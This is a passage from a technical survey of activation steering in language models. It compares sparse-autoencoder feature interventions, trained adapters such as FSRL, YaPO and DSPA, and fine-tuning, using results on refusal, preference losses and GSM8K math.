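Steering with a feature has side effects partly because decoder directions overlap. With $d_1=(1,0)$ and $d_2=(0.6,0.8)$ from the small dictionary used earlier, adding $a\,d_1$ also raises the activation's overlap with $d_2$ by $0.6a$. Suppose feature 1 promotes refusal, and the model refuses once the activation's total overlap with refusal features has risen by 8.

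- If feature 2 also promotes refusal, the total rises by $1.6a$, and a strength of 5 is enough.
- If feature 2 promotes legal jargon, refusal takes a strength of 8, and the model also gets a push of 4.8 toward legal jargon.

We can cancel the unwanted push by using both features. The combination $12.5\,d_1-7.5\,d_2=(8,-6)$ raises the overlap with $d_1$ by 8 and leaves the overlap with $d_2$ unchanged. But this uses up a second feature, which needs a negative strength, and makes the total change 25% longer (10 instead of 8), which may cause damage elsewhere.

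Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found evidence for the helpful kind of overlap. For each of a set of SAE features related to refusal, they measured the lowest steering strength that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. They compared this with the feature's crowding, defined as its average cosine with its 50 nearest neighbors in the dictionary. Unlike mutual coherence, crowding is measured separately for each feature. More crowded features tended to need less strength, with rank correlations of −0.29 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, −0.51 at layer 22, and −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

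The pattern disappeared at layer 24 of the smaller model and was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, at about −0.2. Crowding could rank features by the strength they needed but couldn't predict that strength. Because the team had selected features related to refusal, those features' close neighbors were probably more likely than usual to promote refusal too. Crowding may therefore not help at all for a randomly chosen feature.

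Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, looked at the harmful kind, with 300 SAE features in each of four models. The experiment added each direction at a strength of 1 and counted how many features in a later layer changed noticeably. To first order, the change in later feature $j$ is

$$\Delta u_j\approx a\,\nabla\phi_j(h)\cdot d_i,$$

where $\phi_j(h)$ is that feature's value as a function of the steered activation $h$. A direction that overlaps with many of these gradients will disturb many later features. In GPT-2, crowding was the best single predictor of this disturbance, with a correlation of 0.47. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best predictor was how strongly the direction acts on the logits directly. In Gemma-2-2B, every predictor was weaker.

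Even so, combining the predictors helped pick cleaner features. Duan used the combination to predict which Llama features would be clean. On new text, those features disturbed about a quarter fewer later features, per unit of effect on the output, than the ones predicted to be messy.

If crowded features need less strength but spread their effects more widely, it isn't clear whether they are better or worse for steering. Khan and colleagues didn't measure side effects, and Duan didn't steer toward a behavior. Answering this would require measuring how much damage each feature does at the strength it needs to reach the same target.

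### Answers that recover

A model sometimes abandons a steered answer and starts again. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday tasks while adding the direction of an unrelated SAE feature at every token. They set each feature's strength so that the first attempt would score about 30 out of 100 for relevance. In one trial, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability while steering it with a feature for body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying down, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then gave a reasonable explanation of probability.

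Llama-3.3-70B made more than one attempt in 7.4% of 4,877 steered trials, and in 3.8% of all steered trials its final attempt was better than its first. The four smaller models did this less than 1% of the time, and there were no restarts in 7,892 trials without steering. Dense vectors built from Wikipedia text gave a similar rate in the large model, 3.6%, so the effect isn't specific to SAE features.

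To look for a cause, McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features whose activity differed between answers that matched the question and answers that belonged to another question. Setting these features to zero cut the rate of multiple attempts by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%. Zeroing random features with similar activity had no such effect. The features therefore contribute to multiple attempts, but most still occurred when the features were set to zero.

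Reading the off-topic text can trigger a restart even if the model doesn't detect the intervention itself. When the team gave an unsteered copy of the model the off-topic opening of a steered answer, the copy corrected course in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model in a matched test. About 95% of the copy's corrections succeeded, compared with roughly 50% under steering, so steering also makes the second attempt worse.

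It is harder to explain why the model then stays on topic while the steering continues. Steered text averaged 8.7 on a separate relevance score on its own, and 30.4 when it followed an on-topic passage written without steering. The text the model wrote after a restart averaged 54.5. Some of this gap may come from selection, since the team examined episodes in which the model had recovered.

Open recovery is too rare to explain most steering failures, although the count excludes any recovery without an explicit restart. It peaks slightly below the calibrated strength. Steering harder reduces it, but mainly because the text breaks down into repetition and the model can no longer write a coherent second attempt. In contrast, a prompt telling the model to get back on track if it went off-topic raised the rate of multiple attempts from 7.4% to 31.7%.

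### Does steering restore the model's usual computation?

If steering worked by putting the model into the state it normally uses for a task, a change of normal size should be enough. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this with dense vectors on two tasks: putting verbs into the past tense with a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish with a Llama model. They started from prompts whose examples had scrambled answers and compared them with the same prompts with correct answers. The normal size of the change is the size of the difference between the two prompts' last-token activations at the steered layer.

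The steering vectors that worked were 77 times the natural size in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. As a reference, the team copied in the last-token activations from the correct prompt at the steered layer and every later layer. The steering vectors achieved 54% of the reference effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but less than 2% when the team shrank them to the natural size. Copying the natural activation at the steered layer alone did no better. Successful steering in these cases therefore didn't work by recreating the normal activation at that layer.

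In Llama, other vectors of the same length had little effect, so the direction mattered. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked about as well as the right one, which suggests that much of the effect came from making a large change in some structured direction. The tests cover only one task per model, and the normal computation may depend on other tokens or on several layers together. The tests also didn't measure side effects, though a change dozens of times the natural size very likely had some.

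The same study shows that an edit can change the information a model uses in later computation. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to track a changing state through a series of moves and write down the state after each one. They then edited the activation at one written state to encode a different value, without changing the visible text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for edits in random directions. When the next move was different, the output changed to match.

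This edit needed only one or two dimensions to reach its full effect. It worked because training had given the model a specific place to store the state, and the researchers knew where it was. The edit also varied with the current state rather than being fixed. For the GSM8K target, a similar edit would have to write the correct intermediate result for each problem, so whoever chose the edit would be doing part of the arithmetic.

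### Out of reach, or too expensive?

A single direction can fail either because its success rate stays below the threshold θ at every strength or because it reaches θ only at strengths where the cost exceeds the permitted limit κ.

The refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini is a clear case of the second kind. Setting it to 10 reaches a target of refusing 90% of unsafe requests, but lowers the model's GSM8K score by 12.5 points. That loss is acceptable if the limit is 15 points, but not if it is 5. A vector that has the opposite effect on a third of prompts would be a case of the first kind if its effects stayed linear, since no strength would bring it to 90%.

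Many measured failures don't yet fit either description. At layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B, Khan and colleagues found that 46 of 100 features never raised refusals by 10 points at any strength they tried, up to 20. But a strength of −20 lowered refusals substantially, so these features do affect refusal, and a higher positive strength might have worked. They also tested no strengths between 10 and 20. Some concepts go from under-steered to over-steered within a small range, so a strength in that gap might have worked too.

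Loosening κ helps only if the damaged model can still produce the target behavior. A model that has lost half its arithmetic ability can still refuse a request or mention baseball, but it can't solve more GSM8K problems, because those require arithmetic. For reasoning targets, a direction that hasn't worked by the time the model starts to break down will probably not work at any higher strength.

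## How far do feature interventions reach when they are trained?

When hand-picked features fail to produce a behavior, other features may still be able to produce it. Training is a fairer test of which behaviors feature interventions can produce, because gradient descent can adjust the strengths of thousands of features at once to lower a specified loss.

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) introduced Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL). FSRL freezes the language model and its SAE, and trains only a small network, called an adapter, that computes new feature strengths for every token. They built it to find out which features preference training relies on, not to compete with fine-tuning, but their results also show how much a trained feature intervention can change a model's behavior.

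### The adapter and its loss

The adapter works at a single layer, layer 12 in both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B (the instruction-tuned versions). For each token:

1. It multiplies the activation $x$ by a learned matrix $W_a$ and adds a bias $b_a$. This gives one number $z_i$ for every feature in the dictionary.
2. It applies a soft threshold, $v_i=\operatorname{sign}(z_i)\max(0,\,|z_i|-\tau_i)$, where each $\tau_i$ is a learned positive number. A positive $v_i$ amplifies the feature, a negative one suppresses it, and any $z_i$ between $-\tau_i$ and $\tau_i$ leaves it alone.
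3. It adds $v$ to the SAE's code, sets negative entries to zero, runs the frozen decoder, and adds back the reconstruction error, as in clamping.

For example, suppose the code from the three-direction dictionary is $(1.5,\,1,\,0)$, every threshold is 0.5, and the adapter computes $z=(2,\,-1.2,\,0.3)$. Then $v=(1.5,\,-0.7,\,0)$ and the new code is $(3,\,0.3,\,0)$. A change of −0.7 to feature 3 would have had no effect, because that feature was inactive.

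The adapter is small compared with the model, but it still has many adjustable parameters. With a dictionary of about 65,000 features, $W_a$ contains roughly 151 million parameters, or 6% as many as Gemma-2-2B.

Training uses UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected response. The loss comes from SimPO, an existing fine-tuning method. Let $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ be the average log-probability per token that the steered model gives to the preferred and the rejected response. The loss is the average over all pairs of

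$$\log\!\big(1+e^{\,\gamma-\beta(\ell_w-\ell_l)}\big),$$

with $\beta=10$ and $\gamma=5$. A further penalty on $\sum_i|v_i|$ keeps the number of steered features low. If both responses are equally likely per token, the loss is 5.01, and it falls as the preferred one pulls ahead. Despite the method's name, the model doesn't write anything during training. It only assigns probabilities to responses that already exist.

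### A weight change that depends on the input

Ferrao and colleagues show that this kind of steering resembles a low-rank change to the model's weights. Ignore the step that sets negative entries to zero, and let $S$ be the set of $k$ features whose $|z_i|$ exceeds the threshold. Write $w_i$ for row $i$ of $W_a$. For each feature in $S$, the strength $v_i$ is $w_i\cdot x$ plus a constant, so the steered activation is

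$$x'=x+\sum_{i\in S}v_i\,d_i=\Big(I+\sum_{i\in S}d_i w_i^\top\Big)x+c,$$

where $c$ collects the constants. If a later part of the model multiplies this by a weight matrix $W$, the result is

$$Wx'=\Big(W+\sum_{i\in S}(Wd_i)\,w_i^\top\Big)x+Wc.$$

Steering therefore has the same effect as adding a matrix to $W$, together with a bias. Each steered feature contributes a rank-one matrix, so the total rank is at most $k$. LoRA adds the same matrix for every input, but here the matrix changes from token to token because the set $S$ does.

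Input-dependent features can therefore produce changes that fixed ones cannot. In the earlier example of a model that copies $a=(1,0)$ and $b=(0,1)$, no fixed shift of the output could swap the two. One feature with direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ swaps them if its strength is $-\sqrt2$ on input $a$ and $+\sqrt2$ on input $b$. A single row of $W_a$ can produce these strengths because the soft threshold allows both signs.

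The adapter can learn any reading direction $w_i$, but it can write only along the dictionary's directions $d_i$, whereas a dense adapter can write in any direction. It also reads the activation at only one layer, so it must make the same change for any two inputs whose activations match there, and it can't alter anything the model computed earlier.

Ferrao and colleagues cite a theorem that LoRA can turn one model into another of the same architecture if the rank is high enough. They argue that FSRL inherits this guarantee because its updates are a subset of LoRA's. The guarantee does not follow, because the subset relation shows only that FSRL can do no more than an input-dependent version of LoRA, not how much of LoRA's range it covers.

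### Reaching the loss and losing the behavior

The table compares the original models with versions fully fine-tuned on the SimPO loss and versions that use the adapter. The "no style" rows are discussed below. In AlpacaEval, a language model judges replies to instructions against those of a reference model.

| Model | Preference loss | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
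| 2B, original | 6.99 | 53.5% | 55.8% | 8.5% |
| 2B, full fine-tuning | 2.19 | 4.4% | 61.4% | – |
| 2B, adapter | 2.58 | 7.1% | 56.1% | 1.0% |
| 2B, adapter, no style | 3.90 | 2.0% | 60.1% | 2.9% |
| 9B, original | 6.09 | 75.7% | 61.0% | 34.7% |
| 9B, full fine-tuning | 2.74 | 77.8% | 59.4% | – |
| 9B, adapter | 2.46 | 0.0% | 62.1% | 0.2% |
| 9B, adapter, no style | 2.62 | 18.6% | 62.8% | 5.6% |

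Judged by the loss, the adapter did very well. It steered an average of 95 features per token in the 2B model and 58 in the 9B, and came close to full fine-tuning on the first and beat it on the second. (The fully fine-tuned 9B model was a public checkpoint that the SimPO team had trained, so the second comparison isn't controlled.)

But the steered models could barely write. When asked which actors started out on Broadway, one ran its words together without spaces and invented names. The 9B model's accuracy on GSM8K math problems fell from 75.7% to zero. Full fine-tuning also ruined the 2B model's math, so losing math ability isn't specific to feature interventions.

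The loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities. Suppose the preferred response's average log-probability falls from −1.0 to −3.0, and the rejected one's from −0.8 to −3.25. The loss drops from 7.00 to 2.58, almost exactly as in the 2B experiment, even though each token of the preferred response has become about seven times less likely on average. We can't tell from the loss alone whether the preferred responses became more or less likely.

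The results also differ between scoring text and writing it. The model's score held up on TruthfulQA, which in the version used here depends on the probabilities that the model gives to fixed answers. Scores collapsed on the tests that require the model to write its own reply, where each error becomes part of the input for the next token. A GSM8K score of zero may therefore reflect garbled text as much as a lost ability to do arithmetic.

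The 9B adapter brought the preference loss below 2.6 but moved the model further from producing replies that people prefer. These are different targets under the definition of reachability, so a trained intervention is a fair test of reach only for the score it was trained on.

### Taking away the style features

To see what the adapter relied on, Ferrao and colleagues had a language model sort the features into groups by their descriptions. The "style" group covered features such as punctuation, lists and code formatting, and the "alignment" group covered concepts such as honesty, ethics and safety. The researchers then set the adapter's output to zero for one group at a time.

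In the 2B model, removing the style features raised the loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while removing the alignment features raised it only to 2.63. The 9B model showed the same pattern less strongly. Its loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without the style features and to 2.67 without the alignment features. Ferrao and colleagues call this "style-hacking" and conclude that the adapter lowered the loss mainly through presentation. However, the sorting of features into style and alignment was imperfect. It used only the features' descriptions, and its agreement with a human annotator was moderate to good.

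When new adapters were trained without access to style features, the 9B model recovered part of its ability, reaching 18.6% on GSM8K and a 5.6% win rate on AlpacaEval. Its loss was 2.62, nearly as low as with the first adapter. So style features weren't necessary for reaching the objective on that model, even though the first adapter depended on them. Training with different sets of features can produce almost the same loss but leave the model in quite different states.

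On the 2B model, the loss rose to 3.90, AlpacaEval recovered only slightly and GSM8K fell further, from 7.1% to 2.0%.

### Why did the models break?

One explanation in the paper is that SimPO does not penalize drift from the original model. Many preference methods do, but SimPO relies on a low learning rate to keep the weights close to their starting values. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that without a penalty, the adapter pushed style features to extreme values.

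I think this is plausible but incomplete, since full fine-tuning with the same kind of loss left the 9B model's math ability intact. The adapter's learning rate was also 250 times the one used to fine-tune the 2B model, although lowering it in preliminary runs didn't make the text much more coherent. The obvious experiment is to train the adapter with a drift penalty and see whether the loss still falls as far.

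Ferrao and colleagues' other explanation is entanglement, meaning that features that help with preferences are also involved in arithmetic. On GSM8K problems, style features accounted for 46% of total feature activation in the 2B model but only 16% in the 9B. They use this difference to explain why removing the style features hurt math in one model and helped in the other. However, they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, it rests on only two data points, and the 2B model's math had already collapsed before the style features were removed.

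An earlier version of the 2B adapter reached a loss of 2.60 and still solved 44.1% of GSM8K, compared with 7.1% for the final version at almost the same loss. Feature interventions can therefore reach the objective without the collapse. The earlier version used a different SAE, allowed feature values to go negative, and steered 360 features per token instead of 95. Any of these could explain the difference. I suspect that spreading the change over more features helped, because a small budget can force the adapter to make larger changes in directions the objective doesn't require. But the number of features can't be the whole explanation, because a variant that could only amplify features steered 930 of them and solved just 30.4%.

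### Fixed vectors and fixed budgets

Ferrao and colleagues also tried two simpler interventions on the 2B model. The first was a fixed vector, the average activation on preferred responses minus the average on rejected ones. Its best loss was 5.64, or 5.39 when they computed the difference from SAE codes instead. Both are worse than 5.01, the loss of a model that assigns the two responses equal likelihood.

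They conclude that a single vector, even an optimized one, doesn't have enough capacity for general preferences. The experiment doesn't establish this, because they never trained the fixed vector. On AxBench, a trained vector scored more than twice as high as a difference of averages. Averages are also an especially poor guide here, since a linear classifier at the same layer told preferred from rejected responses only 55% of the time.

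The adapter's behavior suggests that a trained vector might do better. In three sample replies, about Broadway actors, the names of US states and music of the 1920s, the adapter steered the same five features most strongly. Their average strengths stayed in nearly the same proportions, and all five were about 40% higher on the music question than on the Broadway one. So the strongest part of this input-dependent intervention looked much like a fixed vector with a varying strength, at least when averaged over a reply. The other 90 or so features may have varied much more.

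The second test fixed the number of features by keeping only the largest entries of the steering vector for each input, with budgets from 0.1% to 12.8% of the dictionary. The lowest loss was 2.69, at a budget of 1.6%, or about 1,050 features. The learned threshold reached 2.60 with 360 features on average, presumably because it could use many features on some tokens and few on others. Both interventions used far more than three or ten features.

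### How sparse are the alternatives?

Three other methods also use preference pairs or labeled examples to build interventions in an SAE's code, though each is "sparse" in a different sense. *YaPO* (Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues, 2026) trains one steering vector in the code space. *DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) chooses features from the prompt without gradient training. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas, 2026) moves the code by gradient steps while the model is in use.

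| Method | What varies with the input | Features changed per token |
|---|---|---|
| FSRL | features and strengths | 95 (2B) or 58 (9B) on average |
| YaPO | only how much suppression has an effect | no limit |
| DSPA | features and strengths | at most 16 |
| Query optimization | weights on a few fixed directions | no limit |

Even FSRL's 95 features are few only compared with the size of the dictionary. According to the earlier covering calculation, 95 features can capture around half of a random direction.

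### One trained vector in the code space

YaPO learns one vector with an entry for each of about 65,000 features in Gemma-2-2B. It adds this vector to the code of every token, sets negative values to zero, and decodes the result. The loss rewards the preferred response when the vector is added and the rejected response when it is subtracted.

YaPO's vector is defined in a sparse code space, but nothing makes the vector itself sparse. All entries start at zero, but the loss doesn't penalize the number of nonzero entries, and an entry can become nonzero once its feature is active on a training example. The trained vector probably has thousands of nonzero entries. Each positive entry switches on its feature at every token, so YaPO is closer to an arbitrary fixed vector than to a short list of features.

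Bounhar and colleagues tested the method on questions about everyday customs in 15 cultural settings. On multiple-choice questions, it had the highest average accuracy in all five languages when prompts that named the country were mixed with prompts that didn't. In Hindi, accuracy rose from 31.0% to 56.8%, compared with 32.3% for BiPO, which trains an ordinary dense vector with a similar loss. But a vector computed as a difference of averages, without training, reached 50.2%.

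On open-ended questions, the advantage mostly disappeared. YaPO scored higher than the dense vector in Arabic and Hindi but lower in English, Spanish and Portuguese. In English, YaPO also scored slightly below the unsteered model (6.39 against 6.55 out of 10). The dense vector also scored slightly higher than YaPO on Arabic multiple-choice questions with the 9B model.

YaPO's training loss fell much faster than the dense vector's. Bounhar and colleagues attribute this to less entangled features, but YaPO also has 28 times as many trainable parameters, which could explain the difference too, so the speed isn't strong evidence for their explanation.

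Unlike the FSRL adapter, YaPO did little damage. Accuracy on MMLU stayed within about half a point of the unsteered 57.6%. (Ferrao and colleagues measured only 30.1% for the same unsteered 2B model, which rose to 42.0% with their adapter. The low starting point suggests that much of this gain came from answering in the expected format.)

### Sixteen features without training

Of the four methods, only DSPA has a small, strict limit. It uses one SAE at an early layer to read the prompt and another at a late layer to steer. It builds a table from preference pairs, using averaging but no gradient descent. Entry $(i,j)$ is how much more often late feature $j$ is active in preferred responses than in rejected ones, counting only prompts where early feature $i$ is unusually active.

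For a new prompt, DSPA takes the 32 early features that are active on the most tokens, adds up their rows of the table, and selects the 16 late features most associated with rejected responses. While the model generates text, DSPA reduces each of these 16 features by 20% of the largest feature value on the current token, stopping at zero. It leaves inactive features alone, so it usually changes fewer than 16 features per token.

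Wedgwood and colleagues compared it with DPO, a standard method of fine-tuning on preferences, and with a fixed set of SAE features. In MT-Bench, a language model gives each reply in a short conversation a score out of 10.

| Model | Test | Original | Fixed SAE features | DSPA | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | MT-Bench | 3.91 | 3.49 | 4.39 | 4.36 |
| | AlpacaEval | 17.5 | 9.3 | 19.3 | 15.8 |
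| Gemma-2-9B | MT-Bench | 4.39 | 4.33 | 5.02 | 5.05 |
| | AlpacaEval | 21.1 | 13.6 | 20.0 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | MT-Bench | 4.12 | 3.24 | 4.86 | 5.52 |
| | AlpacaEval | 13.5 | 8.6 | 17.8 | 24.6 |

Intervening on a few features can improve open-ended replies about as much as DPO, a kind of fine-tuning, on the Gemma models but not on Qwen. Scores on multiple-choice tests barely changed. Wedgwood and colleagues did little tuning of DPO. The original models in their study were also weaker than the instruction-tuned models Ferrao and colleagues used, so the two studies' AlpacaEval scores aren't comparable.

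The DSPA paper takes the poor results for fixed features as evidence that the choice of features must depend on the prompt. However, the fixed features were tested at a strength of 0.5 instead of 0.2. DSPA's choices also varied less than one might expect, since every feature it reduced in Gemma-2-9B on the opening questions of MT-Bench came from the same group of 50. Editing only active features, and only reducing them, may matter more than choosing features based on the prompt. In a separate test with a cheaper judge, amplifying the features associated with preferred responses worked worse than reducing the others.

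According to a language model's descriptions, 34 of the 50 features relate to managing the conversation, for example with polite openings or filler phrases, compared with 15 in a random sample of 50. Only one of the 50 concerns structure, such as formatting. In both FSRL and DSPA, then, preference data mostly affects features unrelated to a reply's content, but the features differ between the two. DSPA's gains may also partly reflect the judges' stylistic preferences.

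### Gradient steps toward a prototype

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas steer attention queries, the vectors that determine how much each token attends to earlier ones. They train a separate small SAE for each attention head at one middle layer, with 256 or 512 features. For each type of output, they average the codes of labeled examples to get a prototype $c_j$. When the model is in use, they move the current code $z$ uphill on the log of

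$$P_T=\frac{e^{-\|z-c_T\|^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\|z-c_j\|^2}},$$

where $T$ is the target type.

This looks like a search over all the features, but it isn't much of one. The gradient works out to

$$\nabla_z\log P_T=2\Big(c_T-\sum_j P_j\,c_j\Big).$$

The current code cancels out, so it affects each step only through the probabilities $P_j$. Each step is therefore a mixture of differences between prototypes, and with three types of output the code can only move within a plane. Any feature whose average differs between the types can change, so there is no limit on how many change at once.

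In the main test, the model must write a valid path through a grid with walls that is as short, as safe or as long as possible, and a program checks the answer. On Qwen3-4B, the method succeeded on 55.5% of short, 15.2% of safe and 8.4% of long targets. Running the same gradient steps on dense queries gave 54.0%, 14.8% and 7.8%, and adding a fixed difference between average codes gave 54.8%, 14.2% and 8.2%. With about 3,000 test grids, these gaps are close to sampling error. Adding a dense vector to the residual stream succeeded on only 4.2% of safe targets, so where the intervention was applied seems to have mattered more than the sparse code or the gradient steps.

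The sparse code reduced movement relative to the other prototypes. Steering with an otherwise identical autoencoder that lacked the sparsity penalty also reached the target prototype, but caused up to 4.9 times as much of this movement.

Steering often failed even when the code reached the prototype. The steps normally stop once the code is clearly closest to the target prototype, yet about 85% of the paths steered toward safety still failed. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas had fine-tuned each model on the grid task first, so the steering had to bring out one kind of path from a model already trained to write paths.

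None of the four studies trained an intervention to solve math problems that the model gets wrong. FSRL could do this because its adapter works with any differentiable loss, including the log-probability of correct GSM8K solutions. The test would still have to count solved problems.

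## What does fine-tuning reach that feature interventions do not?

Researchers have trained dense vectors, rather than features from a dictionary, to change a model's activations so that it solves math problems. Some of these vectors work nearly as well as full fine-tuning. So when a feature intervention falls short of fine-tuning, the cause could be that it changes activations instead of weights, or that it uses only a few features.

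An unrestricted activation change can do anything fine-tuning can. Suppose we run the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompt and add the difference between their activations to the original model at every layer. The original model then gives exactly the fine-tuned model's output, as long as fine-tuning didn't change the final step from activations to logits. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, call this difference the oracle. Computing it requires the fine-tuned model, so it has no practical use except as a target for simpler rules to approximate.

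### Weight changes as activation changes

Adila and colleagues compare small changes of each kind inside one layer. Besides attention, a transformer layer contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. In most current models it computes

$$\text{MLP}(h)=W_d\,m,\qquad m=\phi(a_g)\odot a_u,\qquad a_g=W_g h,\quad a_u=W_u h,$$

where $h$ is the MLP's input, $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A small change $\Delta h$ to the input changes the output by about

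$$W_d\big[\phi'(a_g)\odot a_u\odot(W_g\,\Delta h)+\phi(a_g)\odot(W_u\,\Delta h)\big],$$

and small changes to the weights change it by about

$$(\Delta W_d)\,m+W_d\big[\phi'(a_g)\odot a_u\odot(\Delta W_g\,h)+\phi(a_g)\odot(\Delta W_u\,h)\big].$$

The brackets have the same form. The extra term, $(\Delta W_d)\,m$, comes from changing how the MLP's hidden units write to the residual stream, and an intervention before the MLP has no corresponding term. A separate $\Delta h$ for every input could often make up for the missing term, but this would be hard to do with a simple rule. An intervention after the MLP avoids the problem by adding to the output directly.

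A layer's output combines the MLP's output with attention's output and the incoming residual stream. In a small Llama model, the MLP's output was 40% to 70% of the size of the whole layer's output. A fixed vector has the same effect whether we add it just after the MLP or at the end of the layer, because both add to the same running sum (normalization aside). The location matters for an input-dependent adapter, which can use only the information in the activation it reads. Adila and colleagues therefore place their adapters at the end of every layer, after the MLP's output has joined the residual stream.

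The adapter replaces the activation $h$ with $h+W_2W_1h$. The matrix $W_1$ maps the activation to eight numbers, and $W_2$ maps those numbers to a change along eight directions. On four models and six tasks, covering common sense, math and operations on nested lists, average accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, with about 0.04% as many trained parameters.

Full fine-tuning was sometimes a weak baseline. The fully fine-tuned Qwen3-4B solved only 37% of GSM8K, although the related Qwen3-8B solves over 80% of the harder MATH500 without further training. LoRA also did slightly better than full fine-tuning on the two larger models.

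Adila and colleagues' adapters are not sparse feature interventions, because training can choose any eight directions per layer, not just eight from a dictionary. For Gemma-2-2B, such an adapter would have about 960,000 trainable parameters. The strength of each direction also changes with every token. When the team instead trained one fixed vector per layer, average accuracy was 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning.

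### Where steering and fine-tuning come apart

The same paper proves that weight changes and activation changes can each do something the other can't, at least for linear changes within one layer. Suppose a layer receives a number $x$ and its MLP computes $F(x)=\max(0,x)$. Both $x$ and $F(x)$ lie on the first axis of a two-dimensional activation, so the layer's output is $(x+F(x),\,0)$.

Fine-tuning the MLP's output weights can send any multiple of $F(x)$ to either coordinate, but it can't move $x$, which arrives through the residual stream. A linear adapter after the layer reads only the sum $x+F(x)$, so it can copy the sum but can't split it. Now suppose we want the first coordinate to stay the same and the second to carry something new:

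| Wanted second coordinate | Value at $x=-1$ | Value at $x=1$ | What can produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $F(x)$ | 0 | 1 | fine-tuning alone |
| $x+F(x)$ | −1 | 2 | steering alone |
| $x$ | −1 | 1 | only the two together |

For the last row, fine-tuning writes $-F(x)$ into the second coordinate, and the adapter then adds the first coordinate to it, which leaves $x$.

This separation is narrow. Each value of $x+F(x)$ comes from only one $x$, so a nonlinear adapter could recover $x$ from that value alone. Fine-tuning could also avoid the limit by changing other layers.

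In practice, training both kinds of change together helped only a little. Adila and colleagues first had to make the two changes perpendicular, because otherwise they learned nearly the same thing. They report gains of up to 3.8% over either method alone. That figure matches the gap on the reading-comprehension test BoolQ, where Llama-3.2-1B scored 88.5% with joint training and 84.7% with a rank-8 LoRA. But a rank-16 LoRA, with slightly more trainable parameters than the joint method, scored 88.4%. Across nine comparisons with the rank-16 LoRA, joint training was ahead in five, by at most 0.6 points, and behind by 5 points in one.

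### One trained vector per layer

The most striking results for fixed vectors come from reinforcement learning on math. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and training makes the ones with a correct final answer more likely. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze the model's weights and trained one vector per layer, which they added to the residual stream at every token. For Llama-3.1-8B, this is about 131,000 trained parameters. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K after training on GSM8K.

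| Model | Untrained | One vector per layer | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |

On the harder MATH benchmark, the vectors recovered 80% to 92% of full fine-tuning's gain on three of the models and beat full fine-tuning on the fourth.

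The scores near zero are misleading because an answer counted only if the model put it in a marked box, and the two general base models probably failed mostly on format. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a better test because it started at 66%, and on that model the vectors matched full fine-tuning.

A follow-up from the same group, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026), trained a vector at one layer at a time. On six math benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 43.8% after full fine-tuning, 42.9% with a vector at every layer, and 40.0% with a single vector at layer 14. These versions sampled each next token from the model's predicted probabilities. The untrained model averaged 14.3% with the same method and 24.8% when it always chose the most likely token. So adding one fixed vector at one layer, the $x+v$ of the first section, can recover most of the improvement in this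 model's math scores from fine-tuning.

The gain was less impressive in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Vectors at every layer raised its average from 11.7% to 25.8%, but the original model already scored 21.5% when it chose the most likely token. Making the model's choices less random therefore achieved about two-thirds of the apparent gain from full fine-tuning.

### What the vectors do in the last two layers

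A vector at the final layer shifts the logits in the same way on every prompt, so it can't favor the right answer to each problem. It still accounted for about half of full fine-tuning's gain in the Qwen model. Sinii and colleagues found that it mainly makes the model more likely to begin its reply with the word "To". When they put "To" at the start of the untrained model's reply, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's effect.

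In Llama, the favored opening was "Step", and the effect was smaller. When the model always chose the most likely token, starting the reply with "Step" worked better than using the vector, plausibly because the vector also changes every later token.

In Qwen, the vector at the second-to-last layer worked mostly through the last layer's MLP and left that layer's attention pattern almost unchanged. Attention also passed on part of the vector, but this part didn't depend on the pattern, because attention weights add up to 1 and a weighted average of a constant is that constant. The vector raised the probability of words about process, such as "calculations" where the model would have written "solution", and of symbols that start a new line or a comment in code.

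The vectors change how the model begins and lays out a solution, while the frozen weights do the arithmetic. The effect of vectors in the middle layers, where single vectors worked best, is harder to explain.

### Latent skills or new ones?

Sinii and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies reasoning skills the model already has. Their argument relies on the working assumption that a steering vector can only strengthen features the network already contains, which is close to what they want to show. They point out that they tried only a narrow range of training settings, and that other tasks or model sizes might need more capacity than vectors provide.

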